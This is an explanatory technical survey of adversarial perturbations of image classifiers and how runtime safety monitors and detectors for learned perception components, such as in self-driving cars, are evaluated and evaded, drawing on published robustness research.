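# Detecting small input perturbations at run time, and what it means for safety monitors on learned components

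## Small perturbations, detectors and runtime monitors

In a camera-based self-driving car, a classifier turns each camera image into a label such as "pedestrian" or "clear road", and other software steers and brakes according to that label. The classifier here is a neural network trained on a large set of labelled images. Because classifiers make mistakes, engineers add a runtime monitor, which checks the classifier while the car is moving. If the monitor flags a label as untrustworthy, it triggers a safe response, called the fallback action, to prevent a collision.

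Two research groups showed independently in 2013 that an attacker can change a classifier's label for an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to see. How reliably a running system can detect such changes affects what engineers can expect of a monitor in cars, aircraft and robots.

On simpler machines, a monitor can apply a simple rule. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. This rule does not work for a car on the road, because the laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be useless. No simple formula over raw pixel values can determine whether a person is standing in the lane either, so the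 monitor has to watch the learned component itself. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists three places to monitor: the input, the output, and the internal representation. Many such monitors learn from data what normal operation looks like, so they have error rates of their own.

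The fallback is often the weaker part of the design. The Simplex architecture passes control to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect component. Such a controller is hard to build when, for example, nothing else on board can recognise a pedestrian. Ferreira and colleagues found that complex systems tend to hand control back to a human driver or brake hard. A handover is dangerous when the driver has no time to react, and so is an emergency stop on a motorway. A false alarm can therefore reduce safety as well as cause inconvenience.

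### Distances and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda correctly, but labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence after a faint computed pattern was added.

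"Slightly" needs a measure. To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Write x for the original list and x′ for the altered one. Two distances between them recur throughout the literature:

- L∞ = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- L2 = √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², the ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up the changes to all the values.

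The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen distance.

In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so 3,072 values. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a common budget of 8/255 in L∞ as an illustration. Under this budget, each value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, about 3% of the range. If every value changes by the full amount, the L2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, the largest the L∞ budget allows.

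A perturbation within the L2 budget of 1.74 can still exceed the L∞ budget of 8/255. For example, turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. That fits the L2 budget, but a change of 1 is nearly 32 times the L∞ budget. The largest L2 distance that 8/255 allows also grows with image size, reaching about 12.2 at 224 × 224 pixels. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance measure and the image size.

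Real attackers do not have to stay within such budgets, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the budgets match real threats poorly. They defend using them, arguing that a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. But a model that withstands perturbations within the budget may still be fooled by a sticker or a change of angle.

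### Altered, unfamiliar or wrong

Work on monitoring often conflates three questions: whether someone altered the input, whether the input is unlike the training data, and whether the output is wrong. The answer to any one of them can be yes while the answer to the other two is no.

A classifier can label an altered or unfamiliar input correctly, and it can mislabel a familiar input that nobody has altered. Suppose an attacker adds a small perturbation to a picture of a stop sign, but the picture still looks ordinary and the classifier still returns "stop sign". In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) made CIFAR-10 pictures unfamiliar by brightening them, as glare might. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so it still labelled about four out of five pictures correctly. The same classifier mislabelled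 127 of the 50,000 unaltered pictures in its own training set.

The answers can also coincide. Ferreira and colleagues mention a network trained on street scenes that had no category for dogs, so any label it gives a dog crossing the road is wrong. Adversarial examples are altered and wrong by definition, but sources disagree on whether they are unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues classify them as unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that work, treats them as a known source of errors on familiar inputs. Both views are defensible because the content of the picture is ordinary, while the fine pattern laid over it may be one that no camera would produce. Given this disagreement, it isn't safe to assume that a monitor built to detect strange scenes will detect small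 perturbations.

A safety monitor's main job is to detect wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues tested how well perfect recognition of unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, would do this. They simulated a perfect detector by using the known source of each picture to flag those from outside the classifier's dataset. With pictures of new kinds of object, the case that suits this method best, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the 18 experiments, because the classifier also made errors on familiar pictures. On brightened, blurred or adversarial pictures, it missed a larger share and rejected many correct labels. Guérin and colleagues call the alternative, rejecting exactly the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that does this.

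However, this definition can be applied only in testing, where the correct labels are known. At run time the monitor doesn't have them, and a monitor that could always detect a wrong label would have to solve much of the classification problem itself. Every practical monitor therefore relies on a substitute, such as traces of alteration, unfamiliarity, low confidence, or disagreement with another sensor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes another: checking whether the internal features that the prediction should depend on are present, since an image can look valid and produce a confident output without them.

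Some errors matter more than others. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as it would have otherwise. Detecting an altered input is still useful even when it causes no harmful error, because an attack that fails on one frame may succeed on the next.

### Counting a detector's errors

Here, a detector is a test that accepts or rejects an input to a model, or the model's answer to it. The following counts are invented and describe one detector run on 1,000 unaltered images and 300 that an attacker has altered.

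| Input | Images | Rejected | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered, label right | 950 | 40 | 910 |
| Unaltered, label wrong | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Altered, label wrong (adversarial examples) | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Altered, label still right | 100 | 55 | 45 |

The false-positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector rejects, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The bypass rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it accepts, here 20%.

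Scored as a safety monitor, the same detector rejected 170 of the classifier's 250 wrong labels (68%) and 95 of its 1,050 right labels (about 9%). Half of the 80 wrong labels it missed came from ordinary images. It also caught ten errors on ordinary images, which the first way of scoring counts as false positives even though a safety monitor should catch them. A published detection rate therefore cannot be used in a safety argument without adjustment.

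Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it for defences that refuse some inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that two early detectors had a false-positive rate of 40% at a detection rate of 70% on CIFAR-10.

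The AUC, the area under that curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random altered input as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is also used to evaluate detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that doesn't require features that separate dogs from cats. They then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far the classifier's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images, reached an AUC of 0.537.

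A detector with a high AUC can still be useless at a low false-positive rate. Suppose detector A gives 90% of adversarial examples higher scores than every unaltered image and scores the other 10% no better than at random. Detector B gives every adversarial example a higher score than 95% of the unaltered images but a lower score than the top 5%. Both detectors have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches at least 90% of the adversarial examples and B catches none.

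A vehicle needs a monitor with a low false-positive rate. One common measure that Ferreira and colleagues list sets the threshold so that 95% of valid inputs pass. For a camera taking 30 frames a second, rejecting the other 5% produces 5,400 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to about one an hour would require a false-positive rate near 0.001%. A system can wait for several rejected frames in a row before it acts, which reduces the number of alarms but delays the response.

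All these rates describe only the altered images that were tested. A stricter measure, robust accuracy, is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Tramèr extends it to classifiers that can reject inputs. An input then counts as a success only if the system labels the unaltered version correctly and, for every altered version within the budget, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Without the condition on the unaltered version, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

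### What the attacker knows

A detector's bypass rate can be near zero or near 100%, depending on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's design and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker can train a stand-in on similar data and look for inputs that pass it, since they may also pass the original. An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the parameters. Attacks that ignore detectors are called fixed, while those designed to fool the classifier and detector together are called adaptive.

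The older terms "white-box" and "black-box" do not always show whether an attacker knows about the detector. The current taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system and places adaptive attacks under that heading. But an attacker can know every parameter of the classifier without knowing that a detector is present, as Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker does. A claim that a detector withstood a "white-box attack" is therefore of little use unless it specifies whether the attacker knew about the detector as well as the classifier.

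Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography to the choice of attacker in a test. The principle is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to keep secret only what the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract. The parameters of a detector that ships in every car of a model line fit neither condition well, since anyone can buy the car. On this view, a test against an attacker who is unaware of the detector is a bare minimum. A detector that fails it is inadequate, but passing it is almost no evidence that the detector can withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

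### Noise, weather and broken sensors

A safety engineer may object that few people have a reason to attack a car's camera, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the financial motive may be slight. Most camera problems are unintentional. Ferreira and colleagues list hardware faults, such as shifted pixels and electronic noise, and outside conditions, such as snow, fog and darkness. These can degrade an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does, but no one has optimised them against the classifier, let alone the monitor.

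On the leaderboards of *RobustBench* (2020), a standard CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered pictures, 73.46% on pictures with common corruptions such as noise and blur, and 0.0% on pictures with small changes chosen by an attacker.

Natural disturbances also tend to change coarse properties of an image. Dario and colleagues built a monitor for a runway-finding camera that checks four such properties: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. Under strong defocus, it caught every image on which the runway finder erred. An L∞ budget of 8/255 caps the shift in average brightness at about 3% of the range, which leaves a much smaller change for a monitor of this kind to detect. The same monitor also did poorly on mild natural faults, catching only about 30% of the errors under the mildest defocus and catching them all under the mildest noise only by rejecting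 99.8% of the images.

Error rates measured on fog or noise should carry over to similar fog and noise, because the weather does not change in response to the test. But random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it at once. Engineers who expect no attacker therefore still have a reason to study adversarial examples, although the search does not measure how often the worst case will occur on the road.

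## Experiments on what small perturbations are like

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. For an image x with n values, a classifier f and a wrong label l, the problem is to minimise ‖r‖₂, the L2 length of the perturbation r, subject to two conditions:

- f(x + r) = l, so the classifier returns the wrong label.
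- x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ, so the result is still a valid image.

The exact minimum is hard to compute for a neural network, so they used an approximate search. The sizes they report are therefore upper limits, and smaller perturbations may exist. They measured distortion as √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), the L2 distance divided by √n, which is roughly the typical change to a single value.

Most of their measurements used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked three linear classifiers, two small neural networks with two hidden layers each, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. They also attacked AlexNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs. The search succeeded on every network and image they tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness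 steps in a digital image.

The neural network with 100 units in each hidden layer mislabelled 1.64% of unaltered test digits and none of the digits it had trained on. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on those training digits to 0%. Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by a random amount, caused no errors at a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice the size of the adversarial distortion. At 0.3, the error rate was 5%. Even at a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, a classifier got 51% of them right.

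Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image rarely finds. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which appear in every stretch of the number line even though a number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. There could likewise be a pocket near every image, although ordinary test images almost never fall into one. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur. If the pockets are small in every direction, a detector can easily test for them by nudging the image slightly at random and checking whether the label changes back.

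### Perturbations that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then gave the images altered for one classifier to the other five. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier mislabelled. Linear A, B and C are the linear classifiers, in order of increasing weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Net 100 and Net 200 are the neural networks, named for the number of units in each hidden layer.

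| Images | Distortion | Linear A | Linear B | Linear C | Net 100 | Net 200 | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Altered for Linear A | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Altered for Linear B | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Altered for Linear C | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
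| Altered for Net 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Altered for Net 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Altered for autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Some of the apparent transfer is ordinary error. Linear C mislabelled 21.1% of the images altered for Net 100, but it also mislabelled 21.2% of unaltered digits. Transfer is clearer in the networks that make no errors on unaltered images. Net 100, for example, mislabelled 20.3% of the images altered for Net 200 and 48.1% of those altered for Linear C, though the perturbations for Linear C were more than twice as large as those for Net 200.

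Perturbations also transfer between networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on the first half fooled a network trained on the second half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they scaled the same perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size stayed at 2.7%. A network of a different shape, trained on the first half, failed on 98% of the scaled-up images.

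Because perturbations can transfer between networks, an attacker without access to the network in a car can develop them on a stand-in. Transfer also weakens any monitor that compares the network's label with a second network's, because one altered image may fool both, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Many small changes that add up

It is hard to see why separately trained networks would share tiny pockets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause, which applies even to a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who shifts each value by up to ε, in whichever direction lowers the total, can reduce the total by up to ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.

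An example is a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures, with n = 3,072 and m = 0.05, that outputs "dog" when the total is above zero and "cat" when it is below. Suppose one picture has a total of +2. At the common budget of 8/255, each shift lowers the total by only about 0.0016 on average, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 4.8, to −2.8, which changes the output to "cat". A shift of 4/255 per value would be enough to change it.

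Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value goes up or down with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out, and if all the weights are equal in size, the standard deviation of the total change is ε·m·√n, or about 0.087. Turning "dog" into "cat" would take a total change 23 times as large, which has a chance of less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. The worst-case change grows with n but the random change grows only with √n, so the ratio between them rises with image size, from 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture to 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

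No feasible number of random trials would find such a change, even though every image with a similar total has an adversarial example well within the budget. Passing a noise test shows that a system copes with noise, but very little about its worst case. Likewise, testing a detector on noise that barely changes the classifier's output does not show how the detector would respond to a perturbation that changes the output a lot.

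Training on random noise is also a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with random noise and another on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. The adversarially trained network mislabelled 17.9% of adversarial examples, compared with 86.2% for the network trained on noise and 89.4% for a network with neither kind of training.

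Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. As evidence, they attacked networks with a single step, calculated as if the network were linear around each image. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a visible change that leaves the digits readable, the attack produced the 89.4% error rate, and the network's average confidence in its wrong labels was 97.6%. A monitor that rejects low-confidence labels would miss most of these errors. A radial basis function network had an average confidence of only 1.2% when it was fooled, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, shallow networks of this type generalise poorly, and the deeper ones they tried were hard to train.

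They also tracked the network's output as they moved an image further in the attack direction. The wrong labels were stable over a wide range, so these adversarial examples lay in broad regions rather than fine pockets. That would help to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because a broad region for one network is likely to overlap with one for another. When a linear classifier and the neural network both mislabelled an image altered to fool the neural network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging twelve networks gave little protection, since images altered to fool just one of them still caused the whole group to make errors 87.9% of the time.

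The difference between pockets and broad regions matters for detection. An image well inside a broad region keeps its wrong label when nudged at random, so a detector can't catch it by checking whether random nudges change the label.

### Image size and untrained networks

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the argument from ε·m·n is incomplete. As n grows, the classifier's weighted sum for an unperturbed image grows too, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to it. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified required an L2 distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

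They also built a problem where linearity does not make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the only way to change its answer was to shift the right half between black and white, which a person would notice.

Deep networks on photographs behave differently from linear classifiers on enlarged digits. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three collections of images, each reduced to four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Attacks needed less distortion to succeed on larger images. For an adversarially trained network on pictures of vegetable seeds, the distortion needed for attacks to succeed on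 90% of the images fell from about 4 steps out of 255 per value at the smallest size to about 1.7 at the largest.

It is still uncertain why adversarial examples exist. Several theorems derive them from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, assuming that each class of images is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes violate this assumption, since each occupies a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as the images get larger. When they put their measurements into one of the theorems, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative and therefore uninformative. They leave open whether the main cause is geometry and data or the design of the networks.

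A theorem from the same year points to the networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, considered convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with random weights and no training at all. They proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single step along the network's gradient changes its answer on a given input. The argument has three parts:

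1. The output of such a network is usually no larger than some constant.
2. Its slope at the input is usually no smaller than another constant.
3. The slope hardly changes nearby, so a step of fixed length carries the output past zero.

The length of a typical image, however, grows with √n, so the step shrinks relative to the image in proportion to 1/√n, which is essentially the smallest perturbation possible. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, the step is on the order of 1/388 of the image's length.

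The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, limits on how fast the layers widen, and smooth activation functions. It does not cover the popular ReLU function, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result there. Since these networks are untrained, overfitting cannot be the cause of their weakness. But the theorem does not involve natural images, so it does not settle whether the perturbations that fool a trained network look unnatural.

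### Directions in which natural images hardly vary

Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial perturbations by the angle of the classifier's boundary. In their account, natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. To classify these images correctly, the boundary must cross the sheet in the right place, but the training data hardly constrain the angle at which it crosses. A boundary that lies almost flat along the sheet can sort the images just as well as a steep one, but it passes close to every image, while a steep one stays far from most of them.

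In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. For an image at distance 1 from the centre along the first direction, the tilt reduces the shortest distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. Nearly all of that 0.16 is in the second direction, where natural images have a standard deviation of 0.001, so the altered image lies roughly 150 standard deviations outside the normal range.

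If adversarial examples arise in this way, a detector should find them easily by checking the directions in which natural images hardly vary. Wiyatno and colleagues likewise list movement away from natural inputs as one explanation for why adversarial examples work. Several early detectors rely on this idea, but attacks designed to evade them have since cast doubt on whether all adversarial examples share a distinguishing feature.

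Tanay and Griffin's evidence for tilting came from linear classifiers. They trained one to tell 3s from 7s, using seven strengths of regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting accidents of its training data. With the strongest regularisation, its weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, the classifier made more errors on new digits, and the perturbations looked like meaningless fine noise. They noticed that perturbations of deep networks look similar and guessed that the cause was the same, but did not test this.

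More recent measurements show how much room there is outside the sheet. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the effective number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard network, this number was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class. Most of the generated images still looked like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower numbers, though even the best had around 250.

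These results suggest that there are many unnatural inputs a detector could flag, but the images in the experiment began as noise. An adversarial example begins as a photograph and stays very close to it, so it is much harder to distinguish from a natural image.

Making the classifier more robust may also remove the signal such a detector uses. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training with stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the sheet of natural images. It proposes that the training undoes the tilt, so that an attacker has to move along the sheet instead of away from it. If so, fooling a robust classifier takes a larger perturbation, but one that looks more natural.

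### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many perturbations consist of patterns that help to classify natural images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it correlates with the correct class. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker within the budget can make that average negative. Ordinary training rewards the use of any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

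To test this, they built a training set in which every label looked wrong. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network label it "cat". They then stored the picture under the label "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result from scratch, and tested that network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

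With false labels chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, each class had one fixed false label, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. Anything visible in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, yet accuracy was 43.7%. The network could only have learned what real cats look like from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that real cats have. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

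Shared features would also explain why perturbations made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred perturbations.

A perturbation is much harder to detect if it adds patterns from natural pictures of cats to a picture of a dog, because a detector looking for unnatural patterns may have nothing to find. The remaining oddity is the combination of a dog's shape with a cat's fine texture. To detect that, a detector has to recognise the dog by its shape without being misled by the texture, and a classifier that could do so would not have been fooled.

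Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there may be other causes besides this one, and Crawford and colleagues tried to separate them. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. They classified perturbations that did as using features of the data. If the copies' outputs barely changed, they called the perturbation an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploits a flaw specific to one network. They describe the two categories as ends of a spectrum.

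On a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 64% of the successful adversarial examples at a budget of 1/255 had almost no effect on the copies. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, so at the larger budgets the attack nearly always used features. Adversarial training shifted this decline to larger budgets. Bugs still made up about 37% of successful attacks at 8/255 and did not fall to 3.5% until 32/255.

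Crawford and colleagues also tried something close to the nudge test, applying small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to the altered images. About 86% of the images deliberately made not to transfer returned to their original label, while 95% of those from an ordinary attack with the same budget of 16/255 kept the false label. So both early pictures describe something real, but a detector based on nudging would mostly catch images in the pockets. On a standard network, the smallest perturbations may therefore be easier to catch, at least when the attacker isn't trying to make them survive the nudge.

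## Detector tests against attackers unaware of the detector

In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed many detectors based on the idea that adversarial perturbations may leave measurable traces in an image. Some researchers trained a network on attacked images, while others measured how unusual an image's internal features were, simplified the image to see whether the classifier's answer changed, or ran statistical tests on whole batches. They tested these detectors mainly with fixed attacks, which were not adapted to evade the detector.

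In these tests, experimenters run a known attack on the classifier, mix the altered images with unaltered ones, and measure how well the detector separates the two. A good result shows that this attack leaves a measurable trace, but not how the detector would do on the worst input within the perturbation limit. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of the image. The attack produces one of them, chosen only for its effect on the classifier.

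The same few attacks recur in these tests. The simplest is the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and are usually stronger. DeepFool stops once the image crosses the nearest boundary between classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the label by a chosen margin.

### Networks trained on attacked images

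Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to a classifier in three steps:

1. They trained the classifier on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, reaching an accuracy of 91.3%.
2. They attacked every training picture, which gave them equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures.
3. They froze the classifier, connected the detector to one of its inner layers, and trained the detector to tell the two groups apart.

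The detector takes the classifier's internal features for a picture and outputs the probability that someone has altered the picture. It was more than 90% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%, although people could not see the perturbations. But half the test pictures were altered, so an accuracy of 90% could mean a false-positive rate of 10%. On a camera taking 30 frames a second, that would be about three false alarms a second.

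The detector's accuracy also depended on the attack used in training. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the single-step attack was 89% accurate against that attack but only 61% accurate against one version of DeepFool. Detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on smaller ones, and Wiyatno and colleagues describe the same weakness in a similar detector. In one case, a detector trained on a small-budget attack did no better than guessing. Another detector, trained on the same attack with three times the budget, was 78% accurate on the small perturbations, so they did leave a detectable trace that the first detector had not learned to find.

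Metzen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with a budget of 1/255. At some settings, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. After they retrained the detector on attacks of this kind, its accuracy was above 70% at every setting. That test used the same kind of attack as the retraining. Carlini and Wagner later used a different attack to defeat the original detector completely.

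Another option is to train the classifier itself to recognise attacks. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a digit classifier an eleventh class for adversarial examples. They attacked an ordinary classifier, then trained a new one on batches that were two-thirds unaltered digits and one-third attacked digits labelled as the new class. On MNIST, the new classifier flagged 99.8% of single-step adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2, which is more than six times 8/255 and large enough for the changes to be visible. Against an attack that changes at most 80 of the 784 pixels, it flagged 83.8% of adversarial examples and mislabelled 16.2%. The extra class reduced accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

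### Density and distance in the internal features

If adversarial examples lie off the thin sheet of natural images, a detector can look for inputs in sparsely populated regions. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, did this with the features in the classifier's last hidden layer, written φ(x). They computed the density

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

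where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the class that the classifier assigned to x, and σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. A low density means that the image has few close neighbours in its supposed class. They also ran the classifier 50 times on each image, switching off a random set of its units each time, and measured how much the output varied. A small statistical model, fitted on attacked images, combined the two measures.

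The two measures catch different attacks. When a repeated-step attack on CIFAR-10 stopped at the class boundary, the output became more variable for 83.4% of the images. When the attack continued well past the boundary, the output became more variable for only 4.0%, because the classifier gave the wrong answer more consistently, but the density fell for 98.8%.

The combined detector had an overall AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The non-adversarial test images included some with random noise as large as the perturbations, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the single-step attack was the simplest but the hardest to detect, with an AUC of 0.722, compared with 0.922 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

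Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For an image with features f(x), the squared distance to the nearest class is

D²(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of the features over the training images of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those averages. The detector rejects an image if the distance is too large.

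Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes. Cats have an average of (2, 0) and dogs an average of (−2, 0). Within each class the features vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.01. D² is then the squared difference in the first feature plus 100 times the squared difference in the second.

- An unaltered picture of a cat has the features (3, 0.1). Its squared distance to the cat average is 1 + 1 = 2.
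- A picture of a dog, altered so that the classifier labels it "cat", has the features (2.5, 0.5). Its squared distance to the cat average is 0.25 + 25 = 25.25.

Both pictures are farther from the dog average than from the cat average. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 5% of unaltered pictures have a squared distance of more than 6 from their own class average. A threshold of 6 accepts the cat and rejects the altered dog. Straight-line distance would wrongly rank the cat as farther away (1.00) than the altered dog (0.71), because it doesn't account for how unusual a value of 0.5 is for the second feature.

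An attacker who knew about this detector would look for a perturbation that changed the label while keeping the second feature near zero. With features of (2.5, 0.1), the altered dog would have a squared distance of 1.25, which is lower than the real cat's. The classifier determines whether any perturbation within the budget can do this, and a fixed attack does not search for one.

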